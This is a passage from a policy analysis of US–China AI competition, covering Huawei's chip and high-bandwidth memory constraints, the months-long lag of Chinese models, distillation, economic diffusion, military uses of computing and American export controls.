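Part of Huawei's problem is manufacturing. Chip factories use light to print circuits on silicon, and better machines print smaller transistors, the switches that do the calculating. Export controls keep the most advanced machines out of China. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, can fit about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's, can fit about 224 million. Epoch AI expects both companies to improve and TSMC to keep its twofold advantage through 2030.

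Huawei could make up for larger transistors with larger pieces of silicon, known as dies, but a smaller share of the finished dies would work. This share is called the yield. If defects fall at random, the chance that a die has none is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the die's area, so yield falls exponentially with size. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. This is probably why Huawei cut each of the two main dies in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, from about 665 square millimetres to 400.

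Outsiders disagree about how bad SMIC's yields are. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports of less than 50% for SMIC's 7-nanometre process, compared with 90% for TSMC's. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan) quotes a later CNAS estimate of 26%. Yields depend on the chip as well as the factory, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean SMIC has got worse.

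High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit in 2026. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it before American restrictions took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, only recently began producing it in quantity. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and another 510,000 will rely on stockpiled or smuggled stacks.

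The remaining 750,000 chips will have slower, more plentiful memory. They work reasonably well for the first stage of answering a user, when a model processes the whole prompt at once. They are much less suited to writing the reply, because the chip then has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly.

### The forecast to 2028 and what could break it

Epoch AI forecasts that if Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it will produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's output of close to 100 million. That would be an improvement on 2026, when Huawei would have produced only about 0.5% as much as Nvidia using Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. The 4% figure for 2026 is not comparable because it includes chips with foreign or slower memory.

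Huawei's position relative to Nvidia improves slowly because Nvidia's lead in memory shrinks while its lead in computing power per gigabyte grows. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and this falls to 11 times by 2028. Over the same period, the computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte rises from 2.7 times Huawei's to about nine times. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia nearly 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

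The forecast assumes that CXMT will devote 100,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025, and that Huawei will get about two-thirds of the memory produced. CXMT could make more or less than that, and Huawei could find memory elsewhere. Epoch AI tested a case in which smugglers supply ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese factories do, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Huawei's output would then rise to 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

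A more likely source of error in the 1% figure is that Huawei may keep making chips with ordinary memory, as it does for half of its 2026 output. Its published plans through 2029 show no sign of this, but a shortage could change them. The measure also matters, since Huawei's share in 2028 is 3.2% if one compares how fast the chips can read from memory instead of how fast they can calculate.

The Korea Times reports that Huawei has since said its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. A better chip would get more computing out of each gigabyte of memory, so Epoch AI's forecast for 2027 may be a little low, but the chip would not increase the supply of memory.

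Other analysts are even more pessimistic about Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's numbers. A hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, close to what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. Epoch AI's estimate is easier to check because it has published its model and inputs.

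### Linking many weak chips

Jensen Huang argued, when he was Nvidia's chief executive, that weak chips needn't hold China back. In an interview discussed in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, he said that AI work can run on many chips at once and that China has plenty of energy, so it could link four or ten times as many. Liao, in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*, likewise thinks analysts should judge Huawei by its whole systems.

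The argument has some merit, because chips in a large system spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. Nvidia's current racks join 72 chips so that any chip can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei already sells a system that joins 384 chips, and planned to ship one with 8,192 at the end of 2026. At that size, the system can't offer full speed between every pair of chips, and data for distant chips has to pass through shared links that may be congested.

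How much this hurts depends on the software and the model. Many recent models are divided into specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips gives the model more memory and each chip less work. Epoch AI thinks such models could run well on Huawei's large systems if engineers can keep most of the data traffic between neighbouring chips, but Huawei has not published the network measurements outsiders need to check this.

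Chinese chips have a mixed record in training AI models. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips, but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers failed to get a training run to finish. In mid-2025, Blablová and Rahman wrote that Huawei's disclosed training runs had used only several thousand chips. More recently, the delivery company Meituan claimed to have trained a model with a trillion parameters (adjustable weights) on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. If the claim is true, the difficulties of 2025 were temporary.

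Linking chips with good networks can help one Chinese company train a strong model, but it does little to increase China's total computing power, which is spread among many competing companies. A system of 8,192 Ascend 950s, each with about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, is equivalent to about 4,100 H100s, and its chips are no longer available for anything else.

The totals may even flatter China, because they rest on theoretical speed and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

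### Hidden capacity and the years after 2030

China may have more AI computing than outsiders have found. Federal Reserve staff treat the data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and the country discloses little. This is a serious objection to any list of clusters, but a weaker one to estimates based on chip supply, because even a hidden data centre needs chips that someone made or smuggled. To match the American stock, China would need a hidden supply about ten times as large as everything ChinaTalk found.

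China's published figures do not suggest such a supply. China had 788 exaflops of 16-bit AI computing capacity in June 2025, according to conference data cited in *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). At 989 trillion operations per second for each H100, that is about 800,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of that year is higher, at 1.2 million, counting legal and Chinese-made chips. Official totals may well omit smuggled chips and military systems, but they give no reason to think outsiders have missed most of China's capacity.

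The case for a growing American lead is weakest in the longer forecasts. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production. That would be only 12–18% of Nvidia's expected output for 2028, but at least 13 times what Huawei makes now.

Huawei also plans to get around its transistor problem by stacking layers of circuits on top of each other, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, and the first AI chip to use the technique is due in 2030. Yield is again a problem, because both dies in a stack must work. If 70% of small dies work, about half of two-die stacks will have two good dies, but with large dies, of which 12% might work, only about one stack in a hundred will. Nvidia expects to stack denser circuits in its chips in 2028, so LogicFolding may do more to stop Huawei falling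 further behind than to close the gap.

Better chip-printing machines would help China more. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in computing after 2030, arguing that by then China might have its own version of the most advanced machines and electricity shortages might be slowing American construction. Epoch AI also thinks China probably won't succeed in building these machines until after 2030.

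China may not need the most advanced chipmaking machines to catch up. It imported about 90 immersion lithography systems, an older type, in each of 2024 and 2025. Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, an American think tank, argues in The Lithography Lever that if those imports continue, China could approach or even reach parity in AI chipmaking within a decade.

If China caught up in chipmaking, it would not immediately catch up in the number of chips installed, but the delay might be short. If sales were still growing 2.5-fold a year, about five-sixths of the world's AI computing power would be less than two years old.

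## What a computing lead buys in AI models, economic growth and military power

The leading American AI companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as their Chinese rivals, but the best Chinese models are less than a year behind the best American ones. The benefit of extra computing power depends heavily on how it is used. Doubling a company's computing power may add only a few months to its lead in models, yet let it serve twice as many customers. A nuclear weapons laboratory may gain nothing from a new AI data centre, because it needs a different kind of machine.

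### How far behind Chinese models are

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". The evidence came from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to a question and vote for the better one. In March 2026, according to Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026), the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, led the top Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, by 1,503 points to 1,464, a gap of 2.7%.

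The 2.7% gap means little, because Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two scores matters. A model that leads by d points should win a share of votes equal to 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). For a 39-point lead, that is about 56%. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap from 2.7% to 1.6% without changing this prediction.

A model that wins 56% of votes has a narrow lead. But voters choose their own questions, and if both models answer well, voters choose between them on style. Harder tests separate the models better, and most researchers who use them express the gap in months.

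Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index and measures how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. By this measure, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025, so the lag was five months. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. Kimi's gap to the top American score grew from about six points to eight, but the lag stayed at five months because it is counted from when an American model first matched Kimi's score. A five-month lag therefore doesn't mean that China will match the newest American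 model in five months. Kimi's score also has a margin of error from 148 to 159, so the lag for any single model could easily be wrong by several months.

Other 2026 estimates of the lag range from four to nine months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in April. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts the lag at up to nine months for late 2026. It also cites Epoch AI's estimate that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind Claude Opus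 5.5.

| Measure | When | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Arena votes, in Stanford HAI's chapter | March 2026 | 39 points, or 2.7% |
| CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, in Digital Watch | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI's cyber tests, in Clark | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Estimates in Tom's Hardware | Late 2026 | 6 to 9 months |

Timing explains some of the spread. American companies release new models every few weeks, so a Chinese model looks best when it first comes out. Kimi K3 ranked third in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). A comparison made in July would have made China look closer to catching up than one made in September.

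The measured gap between American and Chinese models also depends on the choice of tests. Bloomberg Intelligence put China within 6% of the United States in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. By late 2026 the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on another index, from the rating company Artificial Analysis, 28% below Claude Fable 5.2's score of 65. The indexes use different tests, so the two figures don't show that the gap more than quadrupled. Artificial Analysis had also just added tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse.

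Developers can also train their models for the tests. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, developers across the industry routinely buy data that resembles the benchmarks on which their models are weak. The article describes GLM-5.3's scores as genuine but the model as probably narrower than its American rivals. If other Chinese models are also narrower, their lag on popular benchmarks understates how far behind they are on unfamiliar work.

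American companies also hold back their strongest models for a while, so public comparisons don't include them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead for this reason. A reasonable estimate of the lead in late 2026 is six to nine months, and the claim that the gap had "effectively closed" was an overstatement even in March.

### What sixteen times the computing buys

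The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that the 16-fold American advantage in computing power should put China about 13 months behind in AI. The 16-fold figure already counts the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. ChinaTalk explains that the estimate is based on how AI capabilities have grown with computing power in the past. IFP also estimated that China makes up about 6.5 of the 13 months through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

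Each further step in AI capability takes a multiple of the computing power that the last one took, so doubling a lab's computing power moves it ahead by roughly the same number of months whether it starts large or small. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings and is worth about 13 months, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* likens distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which is two doublings, or 6.5 months.

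If the relation holds, the United States would add only about three months to its lead by doubling its computing advantage from 16-fold to 32-fold, and China would cut the lead by about three months if it halved the advantage to 8-fold. Very large differences in spending on chips therefore produce modest differences between models.

IFP's figures fit the observed lag almost perfectly, since 13 months minus 6.5 leaves 6.5. The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because things other than distillation could account for the missing months, such as Chinese labs using their chips more efficiently. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways a lab with little computing power can keep up: inventing better algorithms and improving its data faster than its rivals do, copying their published or leaked methods, or training on their models' outputs.

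ChinaTalk is sceptical about the first of these, since labs with more chips can run more experiments. It puts more weight on the advantages of following, which it calls "drafting", after the way cyclists ride in each other's slipstream. A lab that waits a few months can buy the same training data for much less and avoid paying for ideas that don't work.

### How much distillation matters

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, records the answers and trains a second model to reproduce them. This saves the most computing on skills that the first model learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. Most attempts fail, and each one uses computing power. A company that distils the model gets the successful attempts without running the failed ones. American companies now use more than half their computing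 for techniques such as reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

A weak model can improve greatly by training on a stronger model's output. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. But both models were Chinese, and the small one started far behind, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much a lab near the frontier would gain from training on a slightly better American model.

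Anthropic counted more than 180 million messages that five Chinese companies had collected from its models in five months. In September 2026, three American security agencies called distillation "the core" of Chinese developers' strategy, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). China denies the accusation. Its officials defend distillation as a standard technique, The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports, and the practice is legal and common elsewhere.

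Message counts show how much Chinese companies wanted the data, but not how much it improved their models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) accepts that outputs from American models give a model a good start in reasoning, but denies that they are the main reason for Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that most distillation is fairly harmless, such as using a model to clean up existing data. Saif Khan of the Center for Technology and Statecraft takes a view closer to IFP's, and estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation.

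American companies are inadvertently testing these claims. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect bulk extraction, and Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers collect 90–99% less data as a result. If distillation saves Chinese developers six months, their models should fall noticeably further behind in 2027. But Washington tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused any slowdown.

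The defences may not last either. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. Customers can also see a coding model's actions, such as the files it edits and the tests it runs, even when its reasoning is hidden. Chinese labs can train on those actions and check the resulting code by running it.

Distillation is better at helping a follower stay close than at helping it take the lead. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models partly for this reason. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Zhang thought that copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would make it hard to surpass the original. The American computing lead therefore seems more likely to keep the United States in first place than to put it far ahead.

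### Open-weight models and the cost of running them

Most leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. The most capable open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI data that end around May. Kimi K3.1 Pro later became the strongest open-weight model. A capability that only an American company can sell today is therefore likely to be free to download within a year, including for Chinese factories and the Chinese military.

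Chinese labs release their models openly partly to get around a shortage of chips. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025, so many people used it that the service became very slow. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* explains that publishing the weights lets American hosting companies, which can buy Nvidia's chips freely, serve the users that Chinese labs cannot.

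Training a good model takes a minimum amount of computing power, which several Chinese companies have, but the computing power needed to run it grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI computing to factory equipment and argues that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more than any one training run. A country with ten times the chips can run roughly ten times as many copies of a similar model. That advantage remains even when the lead in capability shrinks to a few months.

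### Ding's theory of diffusion

Whether a few months' lead in AI models, or running many more copies of them, makes a country richer depends on how technology raises growth. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that how widely a country uses a new technology matters more than who invented it.

Ding's theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and have uses in almost every industry. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had rearranged the machines and retrained the workers, which took decades. A country that invents such a technology a few years early gains little if its rivals adopt it faster. According to Ding, fast adoption depends on many competent engineers, and on colleges and technical standards that connect research to ordinary firms.

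Ding contrasts this with an older theory, in which a country rises by dominating the fastest-growing new industries, and tests both theories on three industrial revolutions. In the first revolution, Britain pulled ahead of France because it had many mechanics who could build and adapt iron machinery across the economy. He thinks the cotton industry, the usual explanation, mattered less.

The second case fits his theory best. Germany led the world in chemicals around 1900 and had excellent scientists, but the United States became the leading industrial power. American firms had spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, helped by a large supply of mechanical engineers. In the third case, Japan captured much of the market for consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, and American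 companies made wider use of computers than Japanese companies did.

Three cases are a small sample, and each has other explanations. Japan's economy suffered a property crash in the early 1990s and then an ageing population. The United States in 1900 had a huge domestic market and plentiful coal and iron. The cases are stronger evidence that dominating a glamorous new industry is not enough than they are that diffusion decides the outcome.

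If Ding is right, a seven-month American lead in AI models matters little to economic growth, because firms will take years to reorganise around any model. The lead in total computing power matters more, since widespread use requires many chips. But chips would do little for firms without people who can use them.

### When AI speeds up its own development

The main objection to applying Ding's theory to AI is that AI can help improve itself, which earlier technologies such as the electric motor could not. AI models already write code and help with AI research. If they make that research much faster, the leading country's lead in capability could grow quickly while the follower is still copying the previous year's models.

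A constant lag in months can hide such a change. If China stays six months behind while AI progress doubles in speed, the gap between what the two countries' models can do also doubles. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* takes this kind of scenario seriously and concludes that "it all comes down to compute", because automated researchers need chips both to run and to test their ideas. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by enforcing chip controls and stopping distillation, and that such a lead would be "enormously advantageous" by 2028. Anthropic sells frontier models and would benefit from both measures, which is a reason to check its argument carefully.

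The logarithmic relation in IFP's estimate counts against the objection. If each gain in capability takes several times more computing than the last, automated researchers will also need ever more computing to make progress, and a lead may level off. Faster research also wouldn't shorten the time it takes to build a factory or retrain a hospital's staff. Ding's theory probably holds as long as these slow steps limit growth. It would fail if AI could take over most of them, and some people fear that the first country to reach that point would gain a decisive advantage.

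### Who is adopting AI faster

Adoption should show who is ahead by Ding's standard, but the evidence on adoption is poor. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts adoption by organisations at 88%. Figures this high usually come from surveys that count an organisation as an adopter if any part of it uses AI regularly. The US Census Bureau, which also surveys small firms, found that only about 9% of American businesses were using AI to produce goods or services in mid-2025.

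China's "AI Plus" programme aims to put AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government, as Chan told a committee of Congress. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reported by The Straits Times, found officials encouraging distillation so that factories can have small, cheap models. A model that only inspects welds doesn't need the abilities of Claude or GPT, so a shortage of advanced chips hinders this kind of adoption less than it hinders the development of frontier models.

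The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that AI adoption in Chinese industry could lead to better models. Factories that use AI generate data on physical work, developers train on the data, and the improved models attract more factories. American chip controls do little to interrupt this loop. The mechanism is plausible, and China has far more factories to learn from. It installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, according to the International Federation of Robotics. But most industrial robots repeat programmed movements and use little AI, so the number of robots is a better measure of the opportunity than of AI adoption.

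China's six leading AI companies together bring in about 10% as much revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. Revenue understates the use of Chinese models, though, because many people run them free of charge. Chinese models often process the most text on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, but that ranking leaves out the large customers who buy directly from American companies.

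Recorded Future (2025) expected diffusion to determine who benefits most from AI, but could not tell which country was ahead in it, and this is still unclear. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, warns that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, which is easy to do with "AI Plus". Ding found in 2023 that China ranked far lower on measures of diffusion than on measures of innovation. If that weakness persists, China could match American models and still benefit less from AI than the United States.

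### Nuclear weapons without test explosions

Military users need both kinds of computing. Nuclear weapons designers depend on 64-bit machines such as El Capitan because neither the United States nor China has carried out an acknowledged nuclear test explosion since the 1990s. Plutonium and explosives change with age, and engineers install replacement parts that nobody has tested in a nuclear explosion, so designers have to use simulations to assess whether the weapons would still work.

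As in a weather simulation, the program divides the weapon into small cells and follows each through the detonation. Ordinary explosives compress the plutonium, a chain reaction begins, and the resulting radiation compresses and ignites the fusion fuel.

Computers passed the minimum speed needed for nuclear weapons design long ago. Scientists designed the first hydrogen bombs in the early 1950s with machines that did only thousands of operations a second, though they could also check their designs with test explosions. In the 1990s the American weapons programme judged that simulating a whole weapon in three dimensions would require about 100 trillion operations a second, and it had a machine that fast by 2005. China's Sunway TaihuLight reached about 900 times that speed in 2016, and LineShine is about 22,000 times as fast as the 2005 machine.

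More computing power still helps, but a simulation's detail grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Halving the width of the cells in a three-dimensional simulation creates eight times as many cells, and the program must usually take time steps half as long, so the work grows 16-fold. LineShine's 22% advantage over El Capitan on the TOP500 test would allow cells only about 5% narrower. Laboratories also use extra speed to repeat a calculation with slightly different assumptions, which shows how far they can trust the answer.

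Weapons scientists can trust a simulated nuclear explosion only if the program reproduces real ones. The United States conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and China about 45, so American scientists have far more results to check their programs against. A faster computer doesn't give China the missing data. A more detailed simulation also does little for deterrence, which depends on whether enough warheads would survive an attack and reach their targets.

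### Hypersonic design

Hypersonic weapons fly through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, and designers must predict how the air will heat them and push on them. Turbulence, the small swirls in the air close to the surface, is the difficult part. Engineers describe a flow by its Reynolds number, which rises with speed and size and falls as the air becomes thinner or more viscous. The computing needed to simulate every swirl grows roughly as the cube of that number, so a tenfold increase in the Reynolds number takes about a thousand times as much computing, and doubling a computer's speed raises the number it can handle by only about 26%.

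No existing computer can simulate every swirl of air around a full-size vehicle for a whole flight, so designers use approximate formulas for the turbulence and correct them with wind tunnel and flight tests. With faster computers, they can rely less on the approximations and try more shapes before building one.

A computing lead also doesn't produce a weapon unless a government decides to build it. China paraded the DF-17, a missile with a hypersonic glider, in October 2019. At the time, an American machine led the TOP500, but the United States had no comparable weapon in service. China had invested more in flight tests and had stronger reasons to want such weapons.

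### Cyber operations, intelligence and planning

AI computing is likely to matter most in cyber operations, where a short lead can be valuable. A country whose model can find software flaws that its rival's model can't has several months to repair its own systems and break into others. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models. Chris McGuire puts the lag at about six months in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Earlier UK AISI tests, which Clark describes, found a slightly longer lag on simulated networks, which require a long series of steps, than on narrow tasks.

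More computing also lets attackers make more attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of breaking into a system on each independent try, 100 tries give it a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and 300 tries give it 95%. After that, further tries at the same system add little, but an attacker with more chips can move on to other systems. Repetition doesn't help a model that lacks the necessary skill, so extra computing is useful only if the model is good enough to succeed sometimes. Repeated tries also help defenders find flaws in their own software.

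Intelligence agencies collect far more images and intercepted messages than their analysts can examine. AI models can translate and sort this material, and the computing they need grows in proportion to the amount of material. A country with more chips can watch more places at once. More chips help less when an agency runs out of useful material or of people to check what the models flag.

Military planning needs less computing power. A few servers can run a model that a military staff might use to compare supply routes or draft orders. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) shows Chinese researchers using distillation to build models for such purposes. An army that needs a competent model rather than the best one can distill it or download an open-weight model, and the American lead in computing does little to prevent this.

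### RAND's four competitions

Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), at the American research organisation RAND, studied how AI might change four contests in war: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. They call their assessment preliminary.

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes an example in which 950 cheap drones defeat a smaller number of better ones. The example uses a model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. The model assumes that each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it, so a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. A force of 100 drones would need to be about 90 times as effective per drone to have an even chance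 against 950.

The rule assumes that every drone can find and shoot at every enemy, which is rarely true over a large area. Where it applies, it favours the country that can build the most drones. Each drone needs only a small chip and a model good enough to fly and recognise targets. Beyond that, factories matter more than data centres, and China is strong in manufacturing.

AI could help either side in the contest between hiding and finding. Models can search satellite images for missile launchers, but the enemy can use AI to place decoys and fake radio signals where the models will look. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends that American forces invest in deception, along with mass, cyber resilience and "mission command", in which a commander sets the goal and leaves junior officers to decide how to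 reach it.

Following the recommendation on command would limit what a large data centre can do for an army. A central AI system can direct distant units only while its communications work, and an enemy will try to jam them. To decide for themselves, units need smaller models on their own equipment and officers whose superiors trust them to use those models. The study suggests that the American military may have to change how it operates to get much out of AI. An army with more computing power could lose that advantage if it keeps its old habits and its rival adapts faster.

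## Slowing China down through export controls

Computing power is the AI input that the United States can most easily withhold from China. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues that China already equals or surpasses America in data, research talent, algorithms and electricity, but not in chips. Since 2022 Washington has tried to stop Chinese companies from acquiring enough advanced chips to train and run AI models on a large scale. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats this as half of a strategy, alongside building more computing power in the United States and allied countries.

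### What Washington controls

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending a product to certain countries or customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes most of the American export rules on computing. For advanced chips bound for China it has usually applied a "presumption of denial", meaning it refuses unless the seller makes an exceptional case. BIS also claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Almost every advanced chip factory uses some American machines or software, so Taiwan's TSMC needs American permission to make an advanced AI chip for a Chinese company.

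BIS classifies chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832. At 16 bits it runs half as fast, so its TPP is the same. The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800, slightly below that of Nvidia's A100 from 2020.

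Controls on chip-making machines work more slowly than controls on chips but may matter more, because each machine China can't buy would have produced chips for many years. Washington can't block these sales alone, because the most advanced chip-printing machines come from one Dutch company, ASML, and Japanese companies make other essential equipment. The Dutch and Japanese governments have adopted their own controls. Some American senators think these are too loose and want to force the two countries to match the American rules, as The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reports.

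In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory. China's CXMT now makes HBM3, a generation of this memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence even for goods that other Chinese buyers can get freely. It added 140 names in December 2024 alone, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. The list is easy to get around because a listed company can order through an unlisted one. Huawei has been on the list since 2019, but CFR reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024.

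### From Intel processors to the AI Diffusion Rule

The US government first targeted scientific supercomputers. In 2015 it refused to let Intel supply processors for an upgrade to Tianhe-2, the Chinese machine that then led the TOP500, because it believed China was using such machines for nuclear weapons work. Chinese engineers finished the upgrade with accelerators of their own design, and the improved machine reached 61.4 petaflops on the June 2018 list.

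Critics of export controls often say the Intel refusal backfired. It probably brought Chinese chip designers more money and attention, but they had started years earlier. Sunway BlueLight, which entered the TOP500 in 2011, already ran on Chinese processors.

In April 2021 the United States put seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List. Four were national supercomputing centres, including the one in Shenzhen, and three designed processors. Listing the designers was the harsher step, because it threatened their access to Taiwanese factories as well as to American parts.

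The October 2022 rule covered all of China instead of named buyers. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the rule a year later, describes limits on advanced chips, chip-making equipment and anything destined for a Chinese supercomputer. At first the chip limit applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at high speed. Any numerical limit gives chip makers a reason to design a product just below it. Nvidia slowed the connection between chips and sold China the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the originals. CSIS counts 790,000 of them before BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which does much less arithmetic but has fast memory and therefore suits running AI models that answer users.

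In January 2025, its last month in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy AI chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and other adversaries could buy none. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that BIS could not inspect every data centre, so it would reduce the number of spare chips in the world that might end up serving China. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

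### The H200 decision

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip that calculates as fast as the H100 and has better memory. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. Under its strict conditions, a company could sell China at most half as many units of a chip as it had shipped to customers in the United States, the sales could not delay any American order, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from every shipment.

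The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates how many chips the cap would allow. Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2025. If half were H200s and three-quarters of those went to American data centres, the cap would be about 800,000. The institute raised its upper estimate to one million in case the sales figures were too low. It calculated that a million H200s would have four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make in 2026. Epoch AI later forecast much higher output for Huawei, at 880,000 H100-equivalents, which would make a million H200s worth only a little more than a year of Huawei's production. CFR had warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could otherwise make in a year until 2028 or 2029, but the cap ruled out sales on that scale.

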